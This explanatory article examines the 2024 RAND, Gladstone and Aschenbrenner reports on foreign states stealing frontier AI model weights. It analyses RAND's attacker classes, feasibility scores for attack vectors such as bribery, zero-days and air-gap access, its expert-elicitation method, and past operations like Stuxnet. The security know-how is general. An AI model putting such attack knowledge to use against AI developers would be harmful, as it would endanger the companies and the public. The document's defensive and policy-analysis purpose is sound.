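# The evidence behind the 2024 reports on state theft of AI model weights

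## What did the 2024 reports say about state theft of AI weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. In 2023 and 2024 several authors warned that foreign states could steal the weights of the most capable models, and that the companies holding them could not stop it. The warnings came from researchers at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation; from Gladstone AI, a four-person company working under a State Department contract; and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. All of them were writing about frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build models at or near the best of their time. They wrote for different readers and asked different things of them, which affects how much proof each needed to give.

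### Weights, and what a thief could do with them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a network of simple computing units with a number attached to each connection. The numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them repeatedly as the network processes enormous quantities of text, until its predictions are good. The final numbers are stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) used the term "weights" for every number the model learns this way. Outside estimates put the file for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the reports came out, in the terabytes. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the one file that held Anthropic's weights.

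The weights are valuable because of what went into making them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the training data and engineering work. Running a finished model is much cheaper. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Four tokens make about three words, so a thief with $1 million to spend on computing could generate about 150 billion words.

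The company also can't control how a thief uses a stolen copy. Customers normally reach a frontier model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Safety training offers little protection against a thief either, because anyone who holds the weights can train it away. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that the Gladstone team said the ease and low cost of doing so had swayed them.

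RAND named two things that an attacker would need, besides the weights file, to run the model. One is computing power for inference, which means running a trained model. Terabytes of numbers do not fit on a single chip, so the attacker would need a set of data-centre processors, which is a real expense for a criminal but a small one for a state. The other is the architecture, which is the structure of the network before training begins, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. RAND did not think that needing the architecture would delay an attacker for long. It is far less information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and an attacker might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

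RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a company's other AI assets. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, and most uses of it don't require anyone to read the whole file. But a commercial model has to be online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

People can also take the results of AI research without taking the weights. *Exfiltration* means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission, and stealing weights is one example. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies abilities without copying the weights. RAND still counted distillation among the methods it studied, because its subject included "mimicry" of the weights as well as theft. People can also take a company's training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich,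 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), pointed out that this knowledge is generally spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. An accusation that a foreign company "stole" American AI may refer to any of these, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

People disagreed about how much a stolen copy would have been worth in 2024. Aschenbrenner, the most alarmed of the writers, argued in Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China's government. He worried about the theft of later systems that could do AI research on their own. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was already "too late" to worry about leaks, because capable models with public weights were free to download and improving quickly.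 RAND agreed in part, writing that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no further value once the developer has published them.

### The four documents

RAND's first contribution was a 2023 interim report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny. They listed about 40 *attack vectors*, which are routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They stressed that attackers were already using these routes. Nevo's public comments were milder than much of what followed. He told VentureBeat that current models did not worry him, but that on a conservative extrapolation the industry was "not on track" to protect its weights against the attackers who would want them in a few years.

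Gladstone's report had a longer history. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose remit includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, put out a tender in October 2022 for a study that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, dated their work 26 February 2024. According to TIME it ran to 247 pages, and Gladstone made it public on 11 March. (The title refers to the practice of layering several protections so that no single failure is fatal. RAND recommends the same practice under the same name, which invites confusion between the two.)

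A disclaimer on the first page attributes the views to the authors, not to the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this point to CNN and confirmed that the department had commissioned the report (Egan 2024, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). The report is therefore government-commissioned but not a government finding.

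Theft is a small part of Gladstone's argument. Harris and colleagues were concerned that someone would turn advanced AI into a weapon and that its developers would lose control of it, and they treated theft as a path to the first danger. They wrote that competition pushes companies to build faster at the expense of safety and security, and that inadequate security raises the risk that the most advanced systems "could be stolen from their U.S. developers" and then used against American interests. Their plan, which they called a blueprint for government intervention, included interim safeguards imposed by the executive branch, a new regulatory agency with licensing powers, and civil and criminal liability. TIME reported two of the most drastic proposals: Congress should make it illegal to train models above a certain amount of computing power, and the authorities should urgently consider outlawing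 the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time as a penalty.

RAND announced its final report in its newsletter of 30 May 2024, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and Alstott wrote it, as before, this time with Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. All worked at RAND except Lahav, who came from the security company Pattern Labs and is now chief executive of Irregular. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the report. It was meant to help companies' security teams plan their defences, and to give those teams and policymakers a common vocabulary for discussing them.

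RAND's report sorted attacks into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skill behind them. Most of the later debate relies on these terms, which have stayed in use longer than the rest of the report.

| Class | Kind of operation | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
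| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the best of them more than 100 times a year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in a handful of cases |

Each class has a corresponding *security level*, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand operations of that class. RAND's definitions say a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attack, but for SL5 they require only a plausible claim that the system can likely do so. State theft mainly concerns OC4 and OC5, and the gap between them is large because OC4 covers routine intelligence operations, while OC5 covers those on which a major power has decided to spend whatever it takes.

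RAND listed urgent security measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and running programmes against insider threats. It judged most of these feasible within about a year and wrote that frontier companies had "not yet comprehensively implemented" them. It also wrote that achieving SL5, the highest security level, "is currently not possible", that the missing protections might take five years to build, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND took no position on which models should have which level of protection, and noted a lively debate over whether some models need securing at all.

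In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, a series of essays written to persuade, with one chapter on security. He predicted that AI would surpass human abilities within a few years and that this would decide the military balance between the United States and China. He argued that American companies were protecting their work no better than an ordinary start-up would, and that only a large effort with government help could protect it adequately. He referred readers to RAND's report for the details of such an effort, calling it the best public resource on the subject.

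RAND and Gladstone could draw on similar facts and still need different proof. RAND was writing a guide to defence, so it had to show that an attack was plausible and that a given measure would make it harder. Readers could then decide whether to adopt the measure. Gladstone was asking a government to restrict an entire industry, with criminal penalties. The possibility of theft isn't enough to justify that. One would also want to know how likely theft is, how soon it could happen, how much damage it would do, and whether companies would fix the problem if left alone. Harris and colleagues answered that the danger was so severe, uncertain and irreversible that the plan had to leave a wide margin of safety. The strength of this argument for acting on incomplete evidence depends on how large the danger is.

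### Four claims that need separate evidence

"China can steal our AI" may mean at least four things, and the authors of 2024 often slid from one to another.

The first claim, the *capability claim*, is that some states can steal well-guarded weights. Aschenbrenner supported it with a list of past operations by states and less capable actors, including getting into an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no connection to the internet, altering Google's source code, and stealing 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Good evidence for the claim would be a documented operation against a target defended about as well as a frontier AI company, with investigators able to say how the intruders got in and what they took. The best cases would show intruders both getting in and getting a very large file out, since they could manage the first without the second. A realistic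 test, in which a team with something like a state's resources attacks a copy of the real system, would also be strong evidence.

The *weakness claim* is that AI companies' security could not stop such a theft. RAND's sentence about measures not yet in place is a moderate version. Aschenbrenner made a harsher one when he wrote that the companies were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who run attack tools that other people wrote. If he was right, the companies would have failed at the bottom of RAND's scale, but RAND's version could be true even if his is not. Settling the matter would require information from inside the companies, such as independent audits, the results of attack exercises, incident records, or employees' accounts of what they saw and when. The dates matter because security changes from year to year, and the answer also depends on which attacker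 one has in mind. RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5 because of the limits of available technology, so even a company with excellent security would have fallen short of that level.

The *intent claim* is that states want the weights enough to try to steal them. In 2024 it was mostly a forecast. Nevo spoke of attackers who would be interested in a few years. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world, but conceded in the same chapter that China's leadership probably did not yet take the prospect of human-level AI seriously enough to make the most extreme efforts. Direct evidence would be a leaked or declassified order to collect AI weights, an agent caught with such instructions, or failed attempts that investigators had traced to a government. The weights are valuable and states steal valuable things, so the claim is sensible, but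 this reasoning doesn't show how much a particular state would risk for them, or when.

The last claim is the *occurrence claim*, that states have already stolen weights or other AI secrets. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he was assuming that American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Aschenbrenner also cited firmer evidence, the arrest of a Chinese national whom US prosecutors accused of copying AI code from Google, where he worked. That case concerned code, not weights, and theft by an employee for his own business is not a state operation. Good evidence for the occurrence claim would be forensic traces of a theft, a stolen copy found in foreign hands, a conviction that established a government's role, or an official attribution that gave its reasons. RAND reported that one of the most capable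 models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two. It cited press stories about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024, but connected neither leak with a state. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Gladstone's work in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), found it odd that there were no reports of successfully stolen weights.

A confirmed theft of weights by a state would show that the state wanted them, that it could take them, and that the company's defences had failed on that occasion. Proof that a state could steal weights would not show that it had tried. In the opening lines of his chapter, Aschenbrenner went straight from a claim about weakness, that companies treat security as an afterthought, to the claim that they are "basically handing" the key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, which, read literally, describes something already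 happening.

The reports drew on interviews, past attacks and expert scoring. The interviews covered what company employees, security specialists and officials knew or believed, including things they could not publish. Past operations against other targets, from government databases to nuclear facilities, showed what attackers had been able to do elsewhere. Expert scoring, a form of *expert elicitation*, provided estimates where data were lacking. RAND rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each attack vector, and called the results feasibility scores. RAND's definition combines in one score the chances that the flaw exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to go ahead.

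## How did RAND turn expert opinion into attack scores?

In 2024 nobody had a record of attacks on AI companies from which to calculate how often they succeed, so RAND asked specialists. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that his team "didn't have remotely all of the information" it needed. The team spent more than a year holding interviews and workshops and collecting several hundred written sources. The result most relevant to state theft is a table of 190 feasibility scores, which rate each of 38 attack vectors for five classes of attacker. This table is the closest RAND came to putting numbers on the capability claim. But the scores measure something narrower than whether a state could steal a frontier company's weights, and the experts agreed least about the strongest attackers.

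### The interviews

RAND interviewed 32 people. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior jobs there. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest came from outside the AI industry: six government specialists in information security for national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats.

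Of the 32 experts, 18 had worked inside frontier AI companies, where they could learn how the companies store their weights and who can access them. Fewer are likely to have known first-hand how a major power runs its most important intelligence operations. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that the experts included national security specialists from several countries, and people who worked on attack as well as defence. But RAND did not break the scores down by group, so readers can't tell whether the scores for the strongest states came mostly from people who had seen such operations or from people who had read about them. RAND names some of the experts in the acknowledgements, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and two former White House cyber officials, Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger. Others stayed anonymous, and RAND notes there that not everyone consulted supported every conclusion.

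The first interviews followed an informal list of questions, which RAND printed in an appendix. Interviewers briefly described the project and asked for thoughts on its goals and scope. They then asked which attacks AI companies should be dealing with, which of these were specific to model weights, and which the companies underrated. They also asked for public examples of successful attacks, especially ones that used the more controversial or advanced methods. On defence, they asked which protections should come first and which matter only when the attacker is an insider or a state. Interviewers varied the wording and didn't always ask every question, choosing those that suited each person's expertise.

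These questions are good for building a list of threats and defences, but none covers how likely an attack is to succeed. They also lean towards adding threats, since they include one about underrated attacks but none about exaggerated ones. RAND collected the likelihoods separately, in rounds where an expert could argue for a lower score as easily as a higher one.

### Five sizes of attacker

Before anyone could score an attack, RAND had to define five classes of attacker, which it called operational capacity classes, by the people, time and money behind a single operation and by what the attackers have before they start.

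| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive systems |
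| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each description gives the most that a class can do, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The class names are only examples, so where a name and a definition conflict, the definition applies. If a small country's intelligence service could spare ten people and $1 million for an operation, that operation would be OC3, even though a state ran it.

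One OC5 operation can cost as much as a hundred OC4 operations. RAND cited a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so even the richest state can afford few OC5 operations. It also cited a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which fits its description of OC4 operations as ones the leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that most countries can manage nothing beyond OC4, while a few carry out OC4 operations day to day and save their best people and methods for OC5.

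A single scale loses some information. A state with excellent hackers and few spies has no class of its own, and OC3 includes both a gang of ten professionals and one disgruntled researcher who already has a password. RAND grouped them because defending against them costs about the same. This helps in planning defences, but it makes the OC3 scores harder to interpret, since a high score could be due to the gang or to the researcher.

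### How an attack got on the list

RAND gathered possible attack vectors from published work and from the interviews, then looked for cases in which somebody had used each one successfully against a digital system. It accepted three grounds for putting a vector on the final list:

- It found evidence of a real attack that had succeeded this way.
- Most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely to work. Several attacks specific to AI qualified on this ground.
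- More than one expert testified that attackers had used the method, though no public evidence existed. A small number of advanced methods used by some states qualified on this ground.

Where RAND had no direct evidence, it offered a similar case. The final list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Fifteen are conventional digital attacks on software, passwords and access controls, and five are specific to AI. The other 18 include tapping communications, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting or threatening employees.

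Outsiders can check some of the three grounds more easily than others. Anyone can look up a documented attack, though its target may have been quite unlike an AI company. A majority view about a new method is a forecast. For the third ground, readers have to trust RAND's account of what unnamed people said about secret events. That is a reasonable standard for a defender's checklist, because leaving out a real method would usually do more harm than including an unlikely one. It is weaker support for the capability claim, and the vectors that depend on private testimony are state methods, where that claim most needs support.

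### The scoring rounds

RAND first asked the experts for their own estimates on a scale from 1 to 5. It combined these into tentative scores, showed them to the experts and asked for corrections. Finally, it held in-person workshops where the experts discussed the scores and suggested further changes.

Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. A score may therefore have gone unchallenged because everyone agreed with it, or because hardly anyone felt able to judge it. Readers can't tell which from the table, because it gives one number per cell, with no range and no indication of how many experts assessed it.

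RAND's team set each score by judgment rather than by calculating an average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of choosing a number. RAND described each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. This works well enough when opinions are close together. But if half of the experts who commented on a vector chose 1 and the other half chose 5, the center would be 3, which stands for a 40 to 60% chance of success, even though none of them chose that score.

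RAND also threw out estimates that known facts contradicted. Its example is an expert who says that a class of attacker can't carry out an attack when several attackers of that class already have. The rule is sound, but it probably removed more low estimates than high ones, because one documented success can refute a claim that nobody can carry out an attack, while states rarely publish the failures that would help refute an exaggerated estimate.

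### What a score means

A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20%. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 2 means 20 to 40% and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores that RAND published:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
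| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. An *air-gapped* network has no connection to the outside world.)

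At OC5, 20 of the 38 vectors have the top score of 5 and another nine have a 4. Even at OC4, 18 vectors have a 4 or a 5. How alarmed readers should be depends on the definitions that RAND gave the experts along with the scale.

The imagined victim is an average technology company at SL1, the lowest of the five security levels. It uses multifactor authentication, buys commercial security software and gives new employees basic security training. RAND wrote that this level reliably stops only "the most trivial attackers". If an attack consists of beating a particular defence, though, the experts had to assume that the victim has that defence, so the score for air-gapped networks assumes there is an air gap. Frontier AI companies in 2024 were probably better protected than this victim in several respects. Many of RAND's experts understood that organisations, including AI developers, had already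 adopted many of the listed protections, especially those at the lower levels.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker still has much to do before stealing them. Taking over a company laptop counts if the attacker can use it to move closer to the weights, but not if it is a random laptop with no useful permissions.

The scores partly reflect the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so a low score does not always mean that an attack is difficult. Military takeover gets only a 2 at OC5, although the army of a leading state could presumably seize the offices of an average technology company. The experts must have doubted that a state would do it. The scores therefore include a small part of the intent claim, even though they look like measures of ability.

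Finally, the scores describe 2024. RAND noted that the nature of seven vectors could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific attacks, social engineering and password cracking.

### Why the scores don't add up to a chance of theft

An OC4 operation might take three steps. The attackers bribe an employee to let them into the company's internal network. They use a stock of zero-days to move from there to more sensitive servers. Then they exploit a flaw in the machine-learning software to reach the computers that hold the weights. Each of these vectors scores 4 at OC4, or 60 to 80%. If every step were necessary and independent of the others, the chance of completing all three would be between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or about 22 to 51%.

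But RAND's definition rules this calculation out. When the experts judged whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, they were meant to consider whether the attacker could carry out any attacks that had to come first. The 60 to 80% for the last step may therefore already allow for failure at the first two, and multiplying would count those failures twice. The steps also aren't independent, because a team skilled enough for one is more likely to manage the next.

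The last score can't serve as the answer either, because it gives the chance of making progress against an average company, and the attackers in the example still have to get the file out. None of the 38 vectors consists simply of moving several terabytes out of a company unnoticed, although the size of the file was one of RAND's reasons for thinking that weights are easier to protect than other AI secrets. RAND acknowledged that scoring vectors one at a time leaves out other parts of an attack and attackers' skill at combining vectors. These factors affect its report only indirectly, through the experts' advice on security levels.

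RAND pointed out that its scores are for a single operation and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. A score of 1 covers chances of up to 20%. If ten independent attempts each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so even a score of 1 could look frightening.

Real attempts on one company are not independent, though. Suppose a 20% score means that one company in five has a flaw that always lets attackers succeed. Attackers who tried ten different companies would then have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If they tried the same company ten times, the chance would be only 20%, because every attempt would depend on the same flaw. A company that catches the first attempt may also fix the weakness the attackers were using, but a patient attacker learns from failure. The true figure depends on why attempts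 fail, which the scores don't measure.

The lowest band is too wide to be very informative by itself. RAND called attacks with a score of 1 "likely infeasible" for the class in question, but the band includes both a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and a 19% chance. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 1% in the first case and about 88% in the second.

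The table shows that RAND's experts thought leading states could make progress against an ordinary technology company by many routes, several of which were closed to criminals. A company that prepares only for criminals will therefore have gaps. The table does not give the chance that a state could steal weights from a well-defended AI company, because RAND published no scores for victims at SL2 or above. A five may stand for one useful step in a much longer attack, so a column of fives does not mean that theft is nearly certain. Readers could think it does because RAND's summary says that in most cases, weakness to a single vector can compromise an organisation's security.

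The scores could also be too low. RAND assumed that states have methods its experts had never heard of. It also warned against judging an attack by its market price. If a way of taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, an outsider may count each use as a $500,000 attack, but a state that already has the method pays far less to use it again. There are therefore good reasons to expect errors in both directions, but they don't show which error is larger for any particular company.

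### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to help decide which protections belong at each security level. A protection against a given attack vector went into the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 on that vector. For example, getting an agent hired scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 at OC4, so protections aimed specifically at that threat would first appear at SL4. The team then adjusted the lists in repeated consultations to account for how protections interact and the need for several layers of them.

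The requirements at each level are therefore also expert judgments, and some are round numbers. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL4, hardware should limit the data leaving the protected system each year to a small fraction of the weights' size. RAND suggested 5% and said a more accurate threshold would require more research. It presented the lists of requirements as a rough guide that would need correcting, and did not test them by having anyone attack a system built to meet them. Its statement that SL5 is not yet possible also comes from this consultation, not from a calculation using the feasibility scores.

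### Where the experts split

The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, but far less about OC4 and OC5, across all the attack vectors. Nevo explained to 80,000 Hours that defenders see tens of thousands of attacks by the weakest classes every year and know what those attackers can do, but detect fewer attacks by more capable classes. He said "there is huge uncertainty" about the top classes.

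How much the experts agreed also depended on the kind of attack. RAND found relatively little variation in opinions about conventional hacking, but wide variation about supply chains, physical entry, human spies and unusual ways of reaching data. The experts were especially divided over direct access to zero-days at scale and over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its electrical emissions. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew about the AI-specific attacks, and that insiders are a serious risk.

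The experts also disagreed about the security levels. They broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed over the details of SL3 and over whether it made sense to define SL4 and SL5 at all. Some thought the protections RAND listed for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, including states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND had chosen the people in both groups for their expertise, but their views imply quite different policies. If the first group was right, a company could protect itself from the strongest state with measures that RAND designed for gangs and disgruntled employees. If the second group was right, even SL5 would fail, and building it would waste years of work.

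Nevo rejected both extremes in his conversation with 80,000 Hours. He said past attacks had already disproved the idea that standard industry practice stops the most capable states, but that the opposite view "slightly overstates it", because countries have wanted some pieces of information and never got them. The second point is fair if those countries really tried. The first does not fully answer the optimists in the report. They were defending SL3, whereas RAND described industry best practice as the main content of SL2. SL3 adds insider-threat programmes, tighter limits on access to the weights, and attack exercises by elite outside teams, so it might stop states even if SL2 does not.

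The experts disagreed about how practical some security measures were, as well as how much they would help. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark would let 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 use them through an interface that limits output. The experts also argued heatedly over limiting the output of systems that hold the weights. Some thought this would be extremely useful and barely disturb normal work, while others thought it would do little good and great harm.

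The experts agreed overwhelmingly on two recommendations. Companies should build on modern, well-run systems that let a security team see and control what is happening, and they should use confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights while a chip is using them. RAND could therefore recommend both without settling how strong the strongest states are. The experts' agreement is good evidence for those measures, but it doesn't extend to what states can do. The OC5 column doesn't show this difference. A 5 there looks the same as a 5 for social engineering at OC3, though the opinions behind it may have been much further apart.

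### Three inconsistencies

RAND's report gives the number of experts as 32 in its methods chapter and 31 in its conclusion. The six groups of experts add up to 32, so 31 is probably a mistake, and no result depends on the difference.

The number of attacks open only to states also varies. The summary says that "about a dozen" vectors are likely infeasible for non-state attackers but feasible for states, while later chapters say eight. In the table, nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. The count of eight may leave out military takeover, the only one of the nine that still scores 1 at OC4. "About a dozen" would fit a looser test, since 11 vectors score 1 or 2 at OC3 and at least 4 at OC5. These differences don't change the advice to companies, but the count depends on the cutoff scores, so it would be a mistake to quote any of these numbers as a finding about state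 power.

The third inconsistency, which matters more, is about which attacker a score describes. According to the note under RAND's table, a score applies to an arbitrary attacker from the class. According to the box explaining the scores, it applies to the attacker in the class who is most capable of carrying out that attack. In a class as mixed as OC3, the two readings can imply very different scores. For example, expanding illegitimate access, which means using a foothold to gain further permissions, scores 5 at OC3. That might be plausible for the best-placed insider but much too high for a typical criminal group. The two readings should usually be closer at OC5, which contains a handful of operations by a few states. RAND wrote that it gave the experts the definitions in the box, so the box is the better guide to what they were estimating. On that reading, the scores are higher than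 they would be for a typical attacker in each class.

### How the method compares with formal ones

The *Delphi method* is the best known of several stricter ways to collect expert opinion. RAND staff devised it in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and early users applied it to military forecasting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Experts answer a series of questions anonymously and explain their answers. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's and may revise them. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, the group reaches consensus, or the panel reaches a limit set by the organisers. Anonymity is meant to keep a forceful or prestigious member from swaying the group.

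Like Delphi, the procedure behind the feasibility scores used repeated rounds and shared tentative results. It differed in that the experts did not all answer the same questions and the last stage took place face to face. Khodyakov and colleagues noted that health researchers often add in-person meetings to Delphi, and such meetings have the advantage of letting people explain why they disagree. The *Guidance on Conducting and Reporting Delphi Studies (CREDES) Checklist*, used in medical research, asks researchers to justify any modification, apply it systematically and, where reasonable, define in advance what will count as consensus. RAND did not state what would count as consensus for its scores.

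The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer method that combines discussion with private judgment. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, usually with a lower and an upper bound. The group then discusses the anonymised estimates, and each expert privately makes a second one. The organisers average the second set. The protocol would have produced a range for every cell of the feasibility scores, and readers could have seen which scores of five had little uncertainty.

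A third approach, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, tests the experts. They answer extra questions from their field to which the organisers know or will learn the answers. Experts count for more in the final result if their stated uncertainty fits the facts and their answers are informative. This approach is attractive here because RAND wrote that even some senior security experts do not know of certain state methods or presume them impossible. One could test experts on how often zero-days turn up in real attacks, or how often hired testers break into companies. Good test questions about OC5 operations would be much harder to find because few of the answers are public. An expert on ordinary cybercrime might therefore do well on the test and still be wrong about the best intelligence services.

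RAND's methods chapter does not discuss any of these three methods. It explains that the scores are not true averages because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. It also says that the security levels were too complex and qualitative for a strict formula, but that reason applies to the lists of protections, not the scores. Three full rounds of 190 scores would probably also have been impractical, because each expert would have had to give 570 answers, many about attacks they knew little about.

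The looser procedure suits RAND's stated purpose for the table, which was to inform the security levels and help companies compare their own assumptions with those of other specialists. If a score is wrong by a point, a security team may spend some money in the wrong place. A government that wants to know how likely a state is to steal a particular company's weights needs more than this procedure provides, and a formal method such as Delphi or IDEA would have supplied only part of what was missing. It could have shown how far apart the experts were about OC5, but not which of them was right.

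RAND documented its next exercise of this kind more fully. The 2026 study of AI companies' training methods by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuses the five attacker classes and lists 44 attack vectors. An appendix explains how the team elicited expert judgments, breaks down the participants by expertise, and gives the scheme used to sort their workshop comments. The participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs, whereas in 2024 all five human intelligence vectors scored 1 for OC1 and OC2. The different target may explain the change, because an employee can reveal a training method in conversation but not the contents of a file of several terabytes. The 2026 study is not an independent check on the 2024 scores, since it builds on the same framework and shares two authors, Nevo and Henry Bradley, with the 2024 report.

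## What can past operations show about attacks on AI companies?

Nobody had a record of attacks on AI companies, but decades of attacks on other targets were public. RAND collected hundreds of real examples and wrote that "even organizations that have invested heavily in security have suffered severe breaches". It named American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, US nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. Aschenbrenner made a similar case with his own list. Outsiders can check this evidence more easily than what the experts said in interviews. How much it shows about AI companies depends on how similar they are to the earlier targets, and how similar stealing model weights is to the earlier thefts.

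### The argument by analogy

Neither RAND nor Aschenbrenner set the reasoning out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. States have broken into well-guarded targets.
2. Frontier AI companies are no better guarded than those targets were.
3. An intruder can take weights in much the same way as other secrets.
4. Some states could therefore take a frontier AI company's weights.

Plenty of evidence shows that states break into well-guarded places, but several of RAND's most prominent examples are not cases of state theft. The hackers who took source code from Microsoft in 2022 belonged to Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers. The nuclear power plant examples involve infected USB sticks rather than theft. In 2022 a jury convicted a former CIA engineer, not a foreign spy, of giving the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks. The Lapsus$ case still supports RAND's argument, because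 if that group could get Microsoft's source code, a major intelligence service presumably could too.

The premise that AI companies are no better guarded is a version of the weakness claim, and testing it requires information from inside the companies. Past cases provide only a comparison. RAND made one such comparison using the US intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment, in which the agencies judged that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concluded that security in those sectors is not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. If so, an AI company that protects itself only as well as a power company should not expect to do better.

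The premise about weights is the hardest to support from past operations. Most of the secrets in those cases were passwords, documents or source code, which are much smaller than terabytes of weights and so much easier to copy unnoticed.

### Four cases

Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme in 2009 and 2010, is the best public example of how far a state will go to reach one target. RAND noted that the worm used at least four zero-days. RAND also cited a Yahoo News report that the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz enrichment plant with a USB device, and attacked five suppliers beforehand. The Hindu called the attack American- and Israeli-led and reported that a technical error exposed it. Gellman and Nakashima (2013), in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*,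 wrote more cautiously that the two countries had "reportedly" developed the worm. Most experts accept the attribution, but neither government had acknowledged the operation when RAND published its report.

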